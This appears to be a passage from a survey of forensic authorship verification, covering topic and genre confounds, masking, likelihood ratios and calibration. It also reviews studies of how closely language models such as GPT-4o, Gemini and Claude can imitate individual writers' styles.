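| More than 500 tokens | 4.8% |

An error rate of 10 per cent on ten tokens seems too low, and the test's design probably explains it. By default, the test counts every text in the pool by another author as a different-author case, and the pool mixes all ten languages and nine genres. A system can tell a Korean forum post from a page of a French novel without recognising either author's style. Errors would be more frequent in a dispute where every candidate writes the same kind of English email.

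Identifying an author among many candidates is harder, and text length matters more. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, ranked a text by the right author among its top five candidates 13.5 per cent of the time for texts of up to ten tokens, and 54.3 per cent of the time for texts of more than 500 tokens.

Liu and colleagues found a similar effect in fiction. The gap between their trained judge's same-author and different-author scores averaged 0.41 across passages of 500 to 3,000 words and reached about 0.77 for the longest. However, one of the other three models they trained got worse on long passages.

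### Topic that passes for style

The PAN tasks of 2023 and 2024 show how much a measure's success can depend on recognizing the topic. The task in both years is to decide whether neighbouring paragraphs from Reddit share an author, and each has three versions, with topic controlled more tightly in the later ones. In the rerun by Miralles-González and colleagues, one version of LUAR scored 0.81 on the first version of the 2023 task and 0.62 on the third. On the 2024 tasks, its score fell from 0.78 to 0.60. Roughly 0.2 of its score had depended on different authors writing about different topics.

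The Style-Embedding model, which was trained by comparing writers within the same online conversation, fell much less, from 0.69 to 0.64 in 2023 and from 0.70 to 0.65 in 2024. It scored lower than LUAR when topic could help and higher when it could not. No method did well on the hardest versions, where the best score was 0.69.

Sensitivity to topic is especially a problem for generated text. A model imitating a nautical novelist will usually write about ships, and a measure affected by topic will give the text a higher style-similarity score for that reason.

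### Genre, time and language

The same person writes differently in a review and a short story. *When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with German texts from a single fan fiction site, where the same users post stories, reviews and forum messages. It compared a classifier using thousands of hand-chosen features, a multilingual style embedding, and a version of Google's open model Gemma trained to judge whether two texts share an author. When the training and test texts were of the same genre, the best F1 scores were 0.89 for reviews, 0.80 for stories and 0.78 for forum posts. Guessing would give about 0.5, since half of the pairs shared an author.

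Gemma's score on reviews fell by about 0.2 when its training texts were stories or forum posts. The order of difficulty did not change when the researchers cut or extended every text to 500 words, so length does not explain that order. When they plotted the hand-chosen features, the points grouped mainly by genre rather than by person.

Scores also fall when the two texts in a pair differ in genre. On an English collection that links journalists' articles with their tweets, the embedding scored 0.88 when both texts were articles and 0.69 when one was a tweet, using a threshold that Kiefer and colleagues had set on articles. In an earlier study of the same collection, a prompted Llama 3 model scored 0.77 on pairs of articles and 0.40 on mixed pairs, which is worse than guessing. But Gemma reached 0.87 on mixed pairs after training on such pairs, and in German it generally did best after training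 on a mixture of genres. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from a lack of earlier exposure to mixed genres. *GerAV* (2026), another German benchmark, found a milder effect, with F1 averaging 0.06 higher when training and test data came from the same domain.

An author's style also changes over time. Kiefer and colleagues grouped pairs of texts by the gap between their publication dates. For reviews, F1 fell from 0.90 when the gap was under a year to 0.69 when it was nine to ten years. For forum posts, it fell from 0.76 to 0.68. Each group of reviews had only 446 pairs, so the individual figures are rough, but F1 declined across all ten groups and all three genres, and the drop was already large after the first year.

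Most measures are less accurate outside English. On the PAN attribution tasks of 2018 and 2019, STAR picked the right author for 69 per cent of English texts and 25 per cent of Italian ones. Miralles-González and colleagues' method, which relies on the general training of a multilingual model, scored 80 per cent in English, 62 in Italian and 52 in Polish.

An imitation can therefore score badly for reasons unrelated to its quality. If a model writes tweets in a novelist's style and the analyst compares them with the novels, the novelist's own tweets might score badly on the same test. A fair test compares the imitation with the author's own writing in the same genre and from about the same years, if any exists.

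Some recent texts in human baselines may be partly machine-written. Kiefer and colleagues found no consistent change in accuracy after 2022, but they could not tell which of their texts had involved AI, so this is weak evidence that the problem is small.

### Masking the topic

Content masking tries to remove topic from texts before comparing them. Halvani and Graner (2020) designed POSNoise, which replaces most content words with labels, for verification methods that would otherwise pick up any regularity in a text. It keeps function words, punctuation, interjections, contractions and expressions like "in contrast", which reveal little about the topic.

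An older method, TextDistortion, keeps only the most frequent English words and replaces everything else with asterisks. Halvani and Graner ran six verification methods on seven collections, masking the texts with either TextDistortion or POSNoise. POSNoise gave higher accuracy in 34 of the 42 combinations of method and collection, by up to 10 per cent.

To see how much topic remained, they trained a separate program to sort news stories and online questions by subject. It did up to about 35 per cent better on the original texts than on the masked ones. But using function words alone, it still sorted the texts in the three collections with accuracies of 35, 56 and 70 per cent, well above guessing. Some subjects tend to be written about with particular grammatical patterns, which masking content words cannot remove.

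Their experiments with TextDistortion also show why verification accuracy is a poor guide to how much to mask. When they left the 1,000 most frequent words unmasked, instead of the 170 they had judged best, verification accuracy rose, but so did the accuracy of sorting texts by subject. An analyst who chose the setting with the best verification score would therefore have let through more information about topic.

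Masking discards every preference among content words, such as a writer's habit of always using "commence" instead of "start." This loss matters for some authors, since content words alone were enough to identify six of the eight novelists in Stropkay and colleagues' tests. Masking also requires a separate word list for each language, and the software that labels parts of speech makes more mistakes on slang and misspellings, which are common in the texts that forensic analysts examine. Masked text works better with simple grammar models than with style embeddings, which were trained on ordinary prose, not pages of symbols.

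### Why most matches can be wrong

How often a reported match is correct depends on how common true matches are among the texts examined, so it can't be determined from an error rate alone.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 anonymous texts are by one author, and a measure catches 90 per cent of true matches with a false match rate of 10 per cent, about the level estimated above for LUAR on Amazon reviews.

| | By the author | By someone else | Total |
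|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No match | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,080 matches, 90 are right, or about 8 per cent. The share is low because there are 99 times as many chances to make a false match as to find a true one, even though the measure is no worse than before. If a stricter threshold cut the false match rate to 0.1 per cent but caught only half of the true matches, 50 of about 60 matches would be right, or about 83 per cent.

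Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was the best verifier on AuthBench, with an AUC of 0.968 and an equal error rate of 7.6 per cent. The test pool has 21,808 candidate texts, of which only one or two are by the same author as any given query. At the threshold for equal error, the model would produce about 1,650 false matches for each query. When Huang and colleagues instead used it to retrieve the five closest candidates, these included a text by the right author for 24.7 per cent of queries.

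Searching a large body of generated text for imitations of one writer, or comparing one suspicious text with thousands of writers, can produce many false matches even if the error rate per comparison is low. A match is therefore a reason to look more closely at the text.

### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio separates what the text contributes from how common true matches are:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the author wrote the text ÷ probability of the evidence if someone else did

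In the example, the evidence is the verdict "match". Its probability is 0.90 if the author wrote the text and 0.10 if someone else did, so the ratio is 9. To use it, multiply it by the odds that held before anyone measured the style:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds before the match were 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is one chance in twelve, the same 8 per cent as in the table. If only five people had access to the account that sent a message, and each is equally likely to have written it, the odds for any one of them start at 1 to 4. The same match raises them to 9 to 4, a probability of 69 per cent.

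A text analyst usually can't know the starting odds, because they depend on who had access to the account, who had a motive and where people were at the time, which are facts for the court to weigh. The analyst would have to assume some starting odds to reach a verdict of "same author", but can report a likelihood ratio without them and leave the odds to whoever has the other evidence.

A ratio calculated from the score itself can also keep detail that a verdict discards. With a threshold of 0.2648, distances of 0.15 and 0.26 both count as matches, but distances near 0.15 might be thirty times as common among same-author pairs as among different-author pairs, and distances near 0.26 only twice as common.

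*Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) describes the likelihood ratio as the endorsed standard for evaluating evidence across forensic science. Specialists have long used it to compare DNA and voices, but its use in comparing texts is fairly new.

### Calibration

A ratio of 9 is useful only if the scores assigned that ratio occur nine times as often in same-author pairs as in different-author pairs. Barlow and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting. When a good forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it should rain on about 70 per cent of those days. If it rains on only 60 per cent of them, the forecasts may still rank the days correctly, but the stated probability is too high to take literally.

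Raw scores from LambdaG, the method based on grammar models, can greatly overstate the evidence. On the base-10 scale that Barlow and colleagues use, a log-likelihood ratio of 4 means that the evidence is 10,000 times more probable if the candidate author wrote the text than if someone else did. Many raw scores in their data lie between 50 and 100, and one is above 3,300. They suggest that repetition is the cause. The method adds up every word's contribution as if each were independent evidence, so a writer's favourite construction counts in full each time it appears, even though the tenth use provides much less information than the first.

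The usual remedy fits a straight line to the scores of known pairs by logistic regression:

log-likelihood ratio = α + β × raw score

If the fit gave α = 0 and β = 0.02, a raw score of 60 would become 1.2, which is a likelihood ratio of about 16. The standard check on the result is a cost called Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × (average of log₂(1 + 1 ÷ LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs)

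Here LR is the likelihood ratio for each pair of texts. A ratio of 9 gets a penalty of only 0.15 when one person wrote both texts. When two people wrote them, a ratio of 9 gets a penalty of 3.32 and a ratio of 100 gets 6.66. Lower scores are better. A system that always gave a ratio of 1 would score 1, so any score above 1 is worse than having no evidence. Barlow and colleagues note that the field has not settled what counts as a good score.

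*Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) splits this cost into two parts, one for failing to tell authors apart and one for bad calibration. AUC measures only the first. Barlow and colleagues report that raw LambdaG scores had a cost above 1 on every collection in Nini and colleagues' tests. Logistic regression corrects such scores by shifting and rescaling them, which doesn't change their order or the AUC. A study that reports only AUC could therefore hide bad calibration.

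Calibration needs known pairs that resemble the case, and these can be hard to find. Few analysts have a large collection of threatening letters with known authors, and fewer have one in the right dialect. The expert has to decide which texts are similar enough, and an opposing expert can dispute the choice. Barlow and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with two simple corrections to the raw LambdaG score. The better one multiplies the score by the share of words and symbols that occur only once in the masked text, which shrinks the score more for repetitive texts. On fifteen collections, it beat logistic regression in about 45 per cent of tests and came within 5 per cent in more than half of the tests it lost. It needs no separate set of known pairs, but it still needs a reference collection of other people's writing.

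A ratio also depends on what "someone else" means. All of these tests, like the impostors method, compare against people writing in their own way, so a calibrated ratio of 100 may be far too high if the real alternative is a language model imitating the author.

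## Experiments in which models imitate particular writers

Those comparisons use writing by people who were not trying to sound like the author. Several research groups have tested the harder case, in which a language model receives samples of someone's writing and instructions to imitate it. In some experiments almost no imitations pass as the author's work, and in others almost all do. Most of this variation comes from the design of the tests, which differ in how much of the author's text went into the prompt, how much subject matter the imitation shared with the genuine writing, and which pairs of texts were used to train the verifier to recognize when two texts share an author.

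### Emails, messages and tweets

Zeng and Nini modelled an impostor with no special skills who has a victim's old messages and access to a chatbot. They used emails by 76 Enron employees, text messages and chats by 46 people, and tweets by 60. To produce the forgeries for each collection, they had GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, rewrite one person's text in the style of each target author.

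The researchers tried four kinds of prompt. The simplest was a single sentence asking for a rewrite in the style of the samples. Another had the model write its own instructions, usually a checklist of the author's habits, and then follow them. A role-playing prompt told the model to act as a specialist in mimicry and pay attention to punctuation, phrasal verbs, rare words and misspellings. The most elaborate prompt, called tree of thoughts, had the model draft three plans, vote for the best one over five rounds, write five versions from the winning plan and vote again.

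The researchers scored masked versions of the texts with n-gram tracing, the impostors method and LambdaG, and the original versions with three neural models, LUAR, STAR and AdHominem. After calibration, nearly all the average log-likelihood ratios were negative, so the evidence favoured a different author. STAR's were strongly negative throughout, while AdHominem's stayed near zero and so gave no useful evidence either way. Rejections were strongest for tweets and weakest for emails. None of the prompts did consistently better than the single sentence.

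Starting every imitation in a collection from the same text kept the content constant, but it may also have made the forgeries easier to catch. If GPT-4o kept some of the original writer's grammar, the verifiers were comparing the target author's writing with a mixture of the model's and a third person's. An impostor composing a new message would not have that problem. An impostor who revised each draft in response to a verifier's score would also be harder to catch, but Zeng and Nini did not test this.

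Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. On the Enron emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69 per cent higher in relative terms for imitations than for genuine emails by other people, and the rate for n-gram tracing was 40 per cent higher. Since no rate can exceed 100 per cent, LUAR correctly rejected at most 59 per cent of the genuine emails by other people, and n-gram tracing at most 71 per cent. In all three collections, LambdaG and the impostors method wrongly accepted slightly more imitations than genuine texts by other people.

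### Why a varied vocabulary gives an imitation away

Zeng and Nini's explanation is that GPT-4o repeats itself too little. Someone who ends every email with "let me know if that works" reuses the same words week after week. To measure this, the researchers cut all texts to the same length and calculated how small a file each one would compress to, how unpredictable its words were (its entropy), and its type–token ratio:

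type–token ratio = number of different words ÷ total number of words

Repetitive writing scores low on all three. The imitations scored higher than the target authors' own writing on every measure in every collection.

More varied text can have a lower n-gram tracing score, because extra strings in the disputed text enlarge the number that the score is divided by. Suppose a genuine text contains 1,000 different nine-character strings, 300 of which also occur in the author's known writing, so its score is 0.30. A more varied imitation of the same length might contain 1,200 different strings and share the same 300, which gives a score of 0.25.

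A wider choice of nouns and verbs cannot fully explain the n-gram tracing results, because that method worked on masked text, where that choice makes no difference. The imitations must also have been more varied in their grammar or function words. Zeng and Nini left the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, at the default value. They suggest varying it, which would show whether more repetitive imitations pass more often.

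The extra variety may also be one of the general signs of machine writing that they suspect LUAR and STAR of picking up.

### High scores from shared subject matter

Pass rates are much higher when the imitation and the genuine text have the same content. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) studied 400 ordinary writers. For each test, they had GPT-4.1 summarize a real text by one of the writers. They then gave another model five other samples of that person's writing and had it write a new version of the text from the summary, in the person's style. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, and each model wrote more than 40,000 texts.

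The researchers trained two verification models on the writers' genuine texts and used them to judge whether each output and the original it was based on came from the same person. They repeated the test with four of the text-generating models using the summary alone. The table gives the range across those four.

| Genre | Writers | Judged "same author" with five samples | Judged "same author" with no samples |
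|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 50 | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 150 | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit posts | 100 | 56–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 100 | 17–21% | 8–10% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models imitate people better in structured genres such as news and email than in informal ones. The last column weakens that conclusion, because a model that had seen none of a journalist's writing, only a summary of the article's content, passed as that journalist more than nine times in ten. Reporters tend to cover their own subjects, so a verifier trained on their articles can learn to identify them by topic.

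The difference between the two columns is a better measure of what the samples contributed. The samples added 2 to 4 percentage points for news, about 11 for emails, 6 to 13 for Reddit and 7 to 11 for blogs. The news figures had little room to rise, so the small gain does not show whether journalists are hard or easy to imitate.

Wang and colleagues also trained models to attribute each text to one of the writers in its collection, and counted how often the right writer was among the top five guesses. Giving the imitating model samples of a writer's work roughly doubled this rate, from about 28 to 60 per cent for emails and from 16–20 to 38–44 per cent for blogs. For genuine texts, the rate was 80 per cent for emails and 96 per cent for blog posts. By this measure, models imitated bloggers more closely than Reddit users, the reverse of the order in the table.

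Raising the number of writing samples from two to ten barely improved the models' scores. Results got worse when the researchers chose samples on the same topic as the text to be written, and the top-five rate for emails fell from 69 to 36 per cent in a test with three of the models. The researchers suggest that samples on one topic show less of a writer's range.

Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, reported that five open models imitated academic essays almost perfectly. They compared four prompts, which gave the model progressively more of the essay. The first contained only statistics, such as punctuation ratios and common word pairs. The next two contained one or two of the essay's longest paragraphs and instructed the model to write about something else. The last contained the first half of the essay and asked the model to continue it. Each model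 imitated 1,000 essays under each prompt, and the table gives the percentage that a verifier attributed to the original writer.

| Prompt | Mixtral 8x7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics only | 6 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| One paragraph | 74 | 94.7 | 89.9 | 78.2 | 67.6 |
| Two paragraphs | 91 | 100 | 96.6 | 95 | 98.8 |
| First half of the essay | 100 | 99 | 96.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

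The verifier measures the distance between two texts using strings of three to five characters and a general-purpose embedding of meaning, then compares it with the distances between pairs whose authorship is known. Suppose an imitation is 0.40 from the original, 8 per cent of same-author pairs are further apart than that, and 2 per cent of different-author pairs are closer together. Since 8 is more than 2, the verdict is "same author".

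Jemama and Kumar made each known same-author pair from the first and last 500 words of a single essay. Two parts of one essay share a subject, its technical terms and often an argument, so the verifier learned to recognize passages from the same essay. It could therefore match a competent continuation to the essay, whoever wrote it. Asking other people to finish the same essays would have shown how much of the 99.9 per cent result came from staying on the subject.

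The verifier missed 27 per cent of genuine same-author pairs in a separate collection of conversational essays, compared with 2.5 per cent in the academic essays.

This objection applies less to the prompts with one or two paragraphs, because they included an instruction to change the subject. But Jemama and Kumar did not check how much the outputs reused phrases from those paragraphs, and a verifier that counts character strings would give higher scores to outputs that did.

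Wang and colleagues tried a prompt similar to the continuation prompt, adding the first 50 words of the target text, or the first fifth if that was shorter, to the five samples. They scored only what the model added. The verifiers' pass rate rose from 68 to 73 per cent for Reddit posts but fell from 95 to 91 for emails and from 19 to 15 for blogs. Half an essay is much longer than 50 words, which may explain part of the contrast with Jemama and Kumar. The rest probably comes from the verifiers, since Wang and colleagues trained theirs on separate texts by each person.

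### Copied sentences that look like style

An imitation can also score well because the model has copied from the samples. Gupta and Ishihara found this when they tested Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek 3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro on their 100 Amazon reviewers. They split six reviews by each person into two groups of three, with about 2,100 words in each group. The models used each group as samples for a new review of a type of product that the samples did not cover.

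A simple prompt asked the model to learn the style and write 600 to 900 words. A complex prompt added advice about sentence rhythm, vocabulary, detail and tone, and forbade copying any sentence or phrase. Each model wrote 400 reviews, using two groups of samples and two prompts for each person, for a total of 2,400. A review passed if its LUAR distance from the samples was below 0.2648.

| Model | Passed, simple prompt | Passed, complex prompt | Sentences identical to a sample, simple | Sentences identical to a sample, complex |
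|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 34 | 47 |

Except for Gemini's, the models' imitations passed less often than genuine reviews by a different person, roughly one in ten of which pass at this threshold. This fits Zeng and Nini's finding that LUAR rejects imitations more readily than other people's writing.

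Average distances from the samples lead to much the same conclusions, but the published ranking based on them contains an error. The overall average for GPT-5.2 Pro, 0.435, is lower than both figures it is supposed to average (0.466 and 0.451). The correct value is about 0.458, which would put GPT-5.2 Pro behind GPT-5.2 instead of ahead of it. The error doesn't affect the pass rates.

Gupta and Ishihara looked for copied sentences because Gemini's results were so far ahead of the rest. Their human baseline of 58 identical sentences comes from comparing three of each person's reviews with the other three. This baseline covers 300 reviews, while each count for a model in the table covers 200, so the two are not directly comparable. Per review, the human writers repeated about 0.19 sentences from their other reviews, while Gemini reproduced 3.7 from the samples under the simple prompt and 3.5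 under the complex one. Gemini's rate was therefore 18 to 19 times the human rate, compared with 12 or 13 times if the raw counts are used.

The adjustment also changes the results for DeepSeek, and for Grok under the simple prompt. Their raw counts were below the human baseline, but per review they repeated sentences about as often as the reviewers did.

Some of the sentences Gemini copied were stock phrases that many reviewers might use, such as "happy with this purchase I would buy this again", but others were more distinctive. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini wrote the same sentence with "the developers" in place of "fitbit". Gemini produced more than 640 close variants like this under each prompt, in addition to the exact matches. The instruction not to copy cut Grok's exact matches from 38 to 2 but made little difference to Gemini's.

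Copying an author's sentences lowers the style distance because the copied text has the author's own words, punctuation and grammar, and a model that embeds the whole review cannot separate that text from the sentences around it. A program that pasted in an entire old review would get a distance of zero from that review without having learned anything about the writer's style.

Gupta and Ishihara conclude that Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Another of their results supports this: Gemini was the only model whose reviews scored better when they shared more vocabulary with the samples. But Gupta and Ishihara did not rescore the reviews without the copied sentences, so it is unknown how many of Gemini's passing reviews would still pass.

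People repeat themselves, so a sensible check for copying would allow some overlap. It would compare how often the imitation reuses the author's earlier writing with how often the author does, over similar amounts of text. If a message reused far more sentences from old messages than its supposed author normally does, that would be a reason to suspect forgery, even if its style score was excellent.

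Five of the six models more closely imitated reviewers who wrote more consistently, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.66. How distinctive a reviewer's style was made no reliable difference. Gupta and Ishihara calculated both consistency and success from LUAR distances, so part of the correlation may come from using the same measure for both. They had also chosen the 100 most consistent reviewers from a pool of 2,144, so the pass rates are probably higher than they would be for typical reviewers.

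### Famous novelists

A model's training data may already include a famous writer's books, so researchers often name the author and supply no samples. *Stylometric Approach to AI-generated Texts* (Pawłowski and Walkowiak, 2026) did this with 744 extracts from twentieth-century novels in French, by writers including Céline, Perec, Yourcenar and the Senegalese novelist Fatou Diome. Each of five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Cohere's Command R+ and Command A) summarized each extract in 500 words, then used the summary to write a story of about 2,560 words in the named author's style.

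The researchers measured how often each text used the most frequent words in the collection. They then attributed each text to the author who appeared most often among the five texts with the most similar word frequencies. Random guessing among the 22 authors would be right about 5 per cent of the time.

| Number of frequent words counted | Human texts with the right author | Imitations with the right author |
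|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73% | 29% |
| 500 | 81% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 68% |
| 5,000 | 89% | 86% |

The top row, which uses the 100 most frequent words, is the better test of style because those are mostly function words. On that test the models did much worse than the novelists. With 5,000 words the imitations seem nearly as recognizable as the novels, but that list includes many words about particular people, places and events, which the summaries supplied.

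Even the 29 per cent figure may not measure accuracy, because the figures for imitations appear to come from comparing imitations with one another. A text could then count as a success because it resembled another model's version of Céline, which would show that the models shared an idea of how Céline writes, but not that the idea was accurate. In *PersonalBench* (2026), a test with 50 authors, imitations of different people were easy to tell apart (an AUC of 0.918), but matching an imitation with the real person's writing was much harder (0.632).

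Pawłowski and Walkowiak also found that the models' stories fell into two groups unrelated to the authors being imitated. Many stories had come out too short, so the researchers had asked for longer ones in a follow-up prompt, and the stories written after that prompt formed their own group. The follow-up prompt had changed the frequencies of common words enough to separate these stories from the rest.

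*Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) controls for plot by using texts that all tell the same story. Stéphane Tufféry's book *Le style mode d'emploi* recounts one Paris bus journey in dozens of styles, and GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote 96 of these versions in the manner of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. A classifier trained to recognise the three authors by short strings of characters attributed 97 per cent of genuine extracts correctly. It attributed 66 per cent of the 864 imitations to the intended author, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

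Mistral Large did best, with 76 per cent of its imitations attributed to the intended writer, followed by Gemini at 67 per cent and GPT-4o at 56 per cent. Of the three writers, Céline, with his slang and short sentences, was the easiest to imitate and Proust the hardest. Only 49 per cent of GPT-4o's imitations of Proust were attributed to him.

The classifier had to choose among Proust, Céline and Yourcenar, so a success for Proust means only that a text was more like his work than like that of the other two. This is a much lower bar than being mistaken for Proust. Neither French study fine-tuned its models on the novels, the step that reversed expert readers' preferences in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues.

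### Newer models

The most recent models in these experiments are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026) tested them in *Beating the Style Detector*, using data from an earlier study in which 81 people wrote short personal texts such as thank-you letters, condolences and wedding vows. Each person had written two texts without AI help. The researchers gave the models one of these as a sample and had them write four more texts for that person from a planning prompt. They then measured how close each new text came to the other unaided text, which the models were not given.

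They used LUAR similarity, which is 1 minus the distance, so higher values mean a closer match:

| Text | Average similarity to the person's unseen text |
|---|---|
| Draft by OpenAI's o4-mini, without a writing sample | 0.498 |
| The same draft after the person edited it to sound like themselves | 0.546 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with one sample | 0.643 |
| GPT-5.5, with one sample | 0.649 |
| The person's other unaided text | 0.701 |

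GPT-5.5 closed about three-quarters of the gap between the o4-mini draft and the person's own writing. In 79 per cent of cases, it also came closer to the person's style than the person's edited draft did. Some of the improvement over o4-mini must come from the writing sample, which o4-mini did not have, so the table does not isolate progress between model generations.

Copying explains little of the result. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the average overlap between a draft and its sample was 0.07 for Claude and 0.09 for GPT-5.5, although one of Claude's drafts reached 0.56. In an early version of the experiment, the researchers showed the models both of a person's unaided texts and then scored the drafts against the average of those same two texts. After they corrected this leak, the models' advantage over the human editors shrank from 1.18 to 1.02 standard deviations.

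These similarities look better than the results for the Amazon reviews, but they cannot be converted into pass rates in the same way. Genuine texts by the same person in this study had an average similarity of 0.701. That is a distance of 0.299, which is above Gupta and Ishihara's threshold of 0.2648, so the average pair would be classed as the work of two people. The texts were only about 150 words long, compared with 700 for the reviews, and style measures vary more on short texts. Estimating how many of GPT-5.5's letters would pass as genuine would require a threshold fitted to letters of that length, by the same person and by different people.

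## Whether different metrics and human readers agree

Many of the scores in these imitation experiments came from LUAR. The choice of metric would matter little if every style metric measured the same property, because a text that scored well on one would score well on the others. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper by Yash Ganpat Sawant, tests whether the metrics agree by scoring one set of imitations in several ways. *PersonalBench* describes the same experiment at greater length.

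### One set of imitations, three kinds of metric

Sawant chose 50 bloggers from a collection of posts from 1999 to 2004. Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote five posts for each blogger by each of four methods, 1,000 posts in all. Every prompt contained a neutral summary of a real post by that blogger, and the control prompt contained nothing else. The few-shot method added five of the blogger's other posts. In the profile method, the model read up to ten posts and wrote a description of the blogger's style, then worked from the summary and that description alone. The contrastive method added samples by the blogger, samples by three other people marked as styles to avoid, and statistics such as average sentence length.

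The first metric was LUAR similarity between five imitations and five real posts. The second used the open model GLM-4 32B as a judge, which gave a trait match rate (the share of five style questions it answered with yes) and a same-author verdict. The third compared the frequencies of 60 function words. The last two rows of the table show the scores for real posts.

| Text compared with the blogger's posts | LUAR | Trait match rate | Judged "same author" | Function words |
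|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.484 | 0.384 | 22% | 0.741 |
| Few-shot | 0.508 | 0.433 | 31% | 0.749 |
| Profile | 0.502 | 0.542 | 29% | 0.761 |
| Contrastive | 0.494 | 0.447 | 36% | 0.752 |
| The same blogger's other posts | 0.756 | 0.427 | 30% | 0.742 |
| A different blogger's posts | 0.626 | 0.390 | 7% | 0.695 |

The profile method scored much higher than the others on traits, the contrastive method did best on same-author verdicts, and the four methods' LUAR scores were nearly the same. Across the 1,000 posts, LUAR's correlation was 0.013 with the trait match rate and 0.026 with function words, and the correlation between traits and function words was 0.067. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

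Sawant concludes that the metrics measure different things. Random noise also weakens correlations, so it is worth checking how much noise the result would need:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one metric × reliability of the other)

If only 30 per cent of each metric's variation were signal rather than noise (a reliability of 0.3), a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.15. That is twice the upper end of Sawant's 95 per cent interval for LUAR and traits (0.075), so noise alone is unlikely to explain the weak correlation. But all 1,000 posts came from one model, and the four methods differed by only 0.024 on LUAR, which left little real variation for the metrics to agree on. They might agree better on a collection with both very good and very bad imitations.

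A text can get a high function-word score without imitating anyone. The control posts, written without any sample of the blogger's prose, scored 0.741, almost the same as the blogger's own posts (0.742). Sawant suggests that models use function words at average rates whatever the prompt. An average text is fairly close to everyone's writing. If "the" makes up 4 per cent of one blogger's words and 6 per cent of another's, a text at 5 per cent is closer to each of them than they are to each other.

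### A judge that rated imitations above the author

The profile method's posts had 54 per cent of the traits that the judge looked for, while the bloggers' own posts had 43 per cent. Sawant attributes this to circularity. The judge wrote its questions by reading the blogger's posts and picking out the most noticeable habits, and Qwen prepared its profile the same way, so the imitation followed a list much like the one the judge used to score it.

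Suppose a blogger opens two in five posts with a question, and both the imitating model and the judge model detect this habit. The imitator, working from its profile of the blogger, opens every post with a question, and the judge gives it full marks for a trait that most of the blogger's real posts lack. Using a judge from a different model family, as Sawant did, does not prevent this, because both models tend to detect the same conspicuous traits.

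The traits also did little to identify anyone, since other bloggers' posts matched 39 per cent of them. They weren't stable either. When Sawant had the judge list each of ten bloggers' traits three times, the average overlap between lists for the same blogger was 0.22. Overlap here is the number of traits two lists share divided by the number of distinct traits across both, so two lists of five that share two traits would have an overlap of 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25.

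The same-author verdicts look more promising, because the judge accepted 30 per cent of genuine pairs and only 7 per cent of pairs by different bloggers. But it also accepted 22 per cent of the control posts, probably because of their subject matter. Each generated post covered the same subject as a real post by the blogger, and the judge may have counted this in its favour despite being told to ignore topic.

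### When the prompt contains the author's words

Sawant also tried prompts that replaced the neutral summary with the first sentence of the real post. The control posts then passed as the blogger's work 50 per cent of the time, up from 22 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for genuine posts. First sentences in these blogs can be hundreds of characters long, and they add the writer's vocabulary, punctuation and tone to a prompt that is supposed to contain none of them.

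The leak also reversed a comparison between methods. Adding five samples of the blogger's writing seemed to lower the trait match rate by 0.080 when the prompt contained first sentences, but raised it by 0.049 when the prompt contained neutral summaries. An experiment without the control condition could not have revealed either effect.

### The wrong author or a machine

LUAR rated the imitations as further from their target bloggers than different bloggers are from each other. Either the model failed to capture each blogger's style, or LUAR's scores were affected by features of machine writing in general, as Zeng and Nini suspect they are.

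Sawant gives three reasons to doubt that LUAR merely detects machine text. LUAR easily distinguished imitations of different bloggers, which a detector of machine text would have scored alike. It gave lower similarity scores between Qwen and GLM-4 texts (0.753) than among Qwen texts (0.918) or among GLM-4 texts (0.839), so it also distinguishes between models. In a smaller test with ten bloggers, where GLM-4 wrote the imitations, the choice of method shifted the LUAR score by up to 0.16.

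These results rule out the idea that LUAR detects machine origin and nothing else. They are compatible with LUAR detecting both, and figures in *PersonalBench* allow a rough estimate of each part. Besides comparing each imitation with its target, Sawant compared it with bloggers it was not meant to resemble:

| | Right author | Wrong author | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 0.756 | 0.626 | 0.130 |
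| Imitations | 0.497 | 0.459 | 0.038 |

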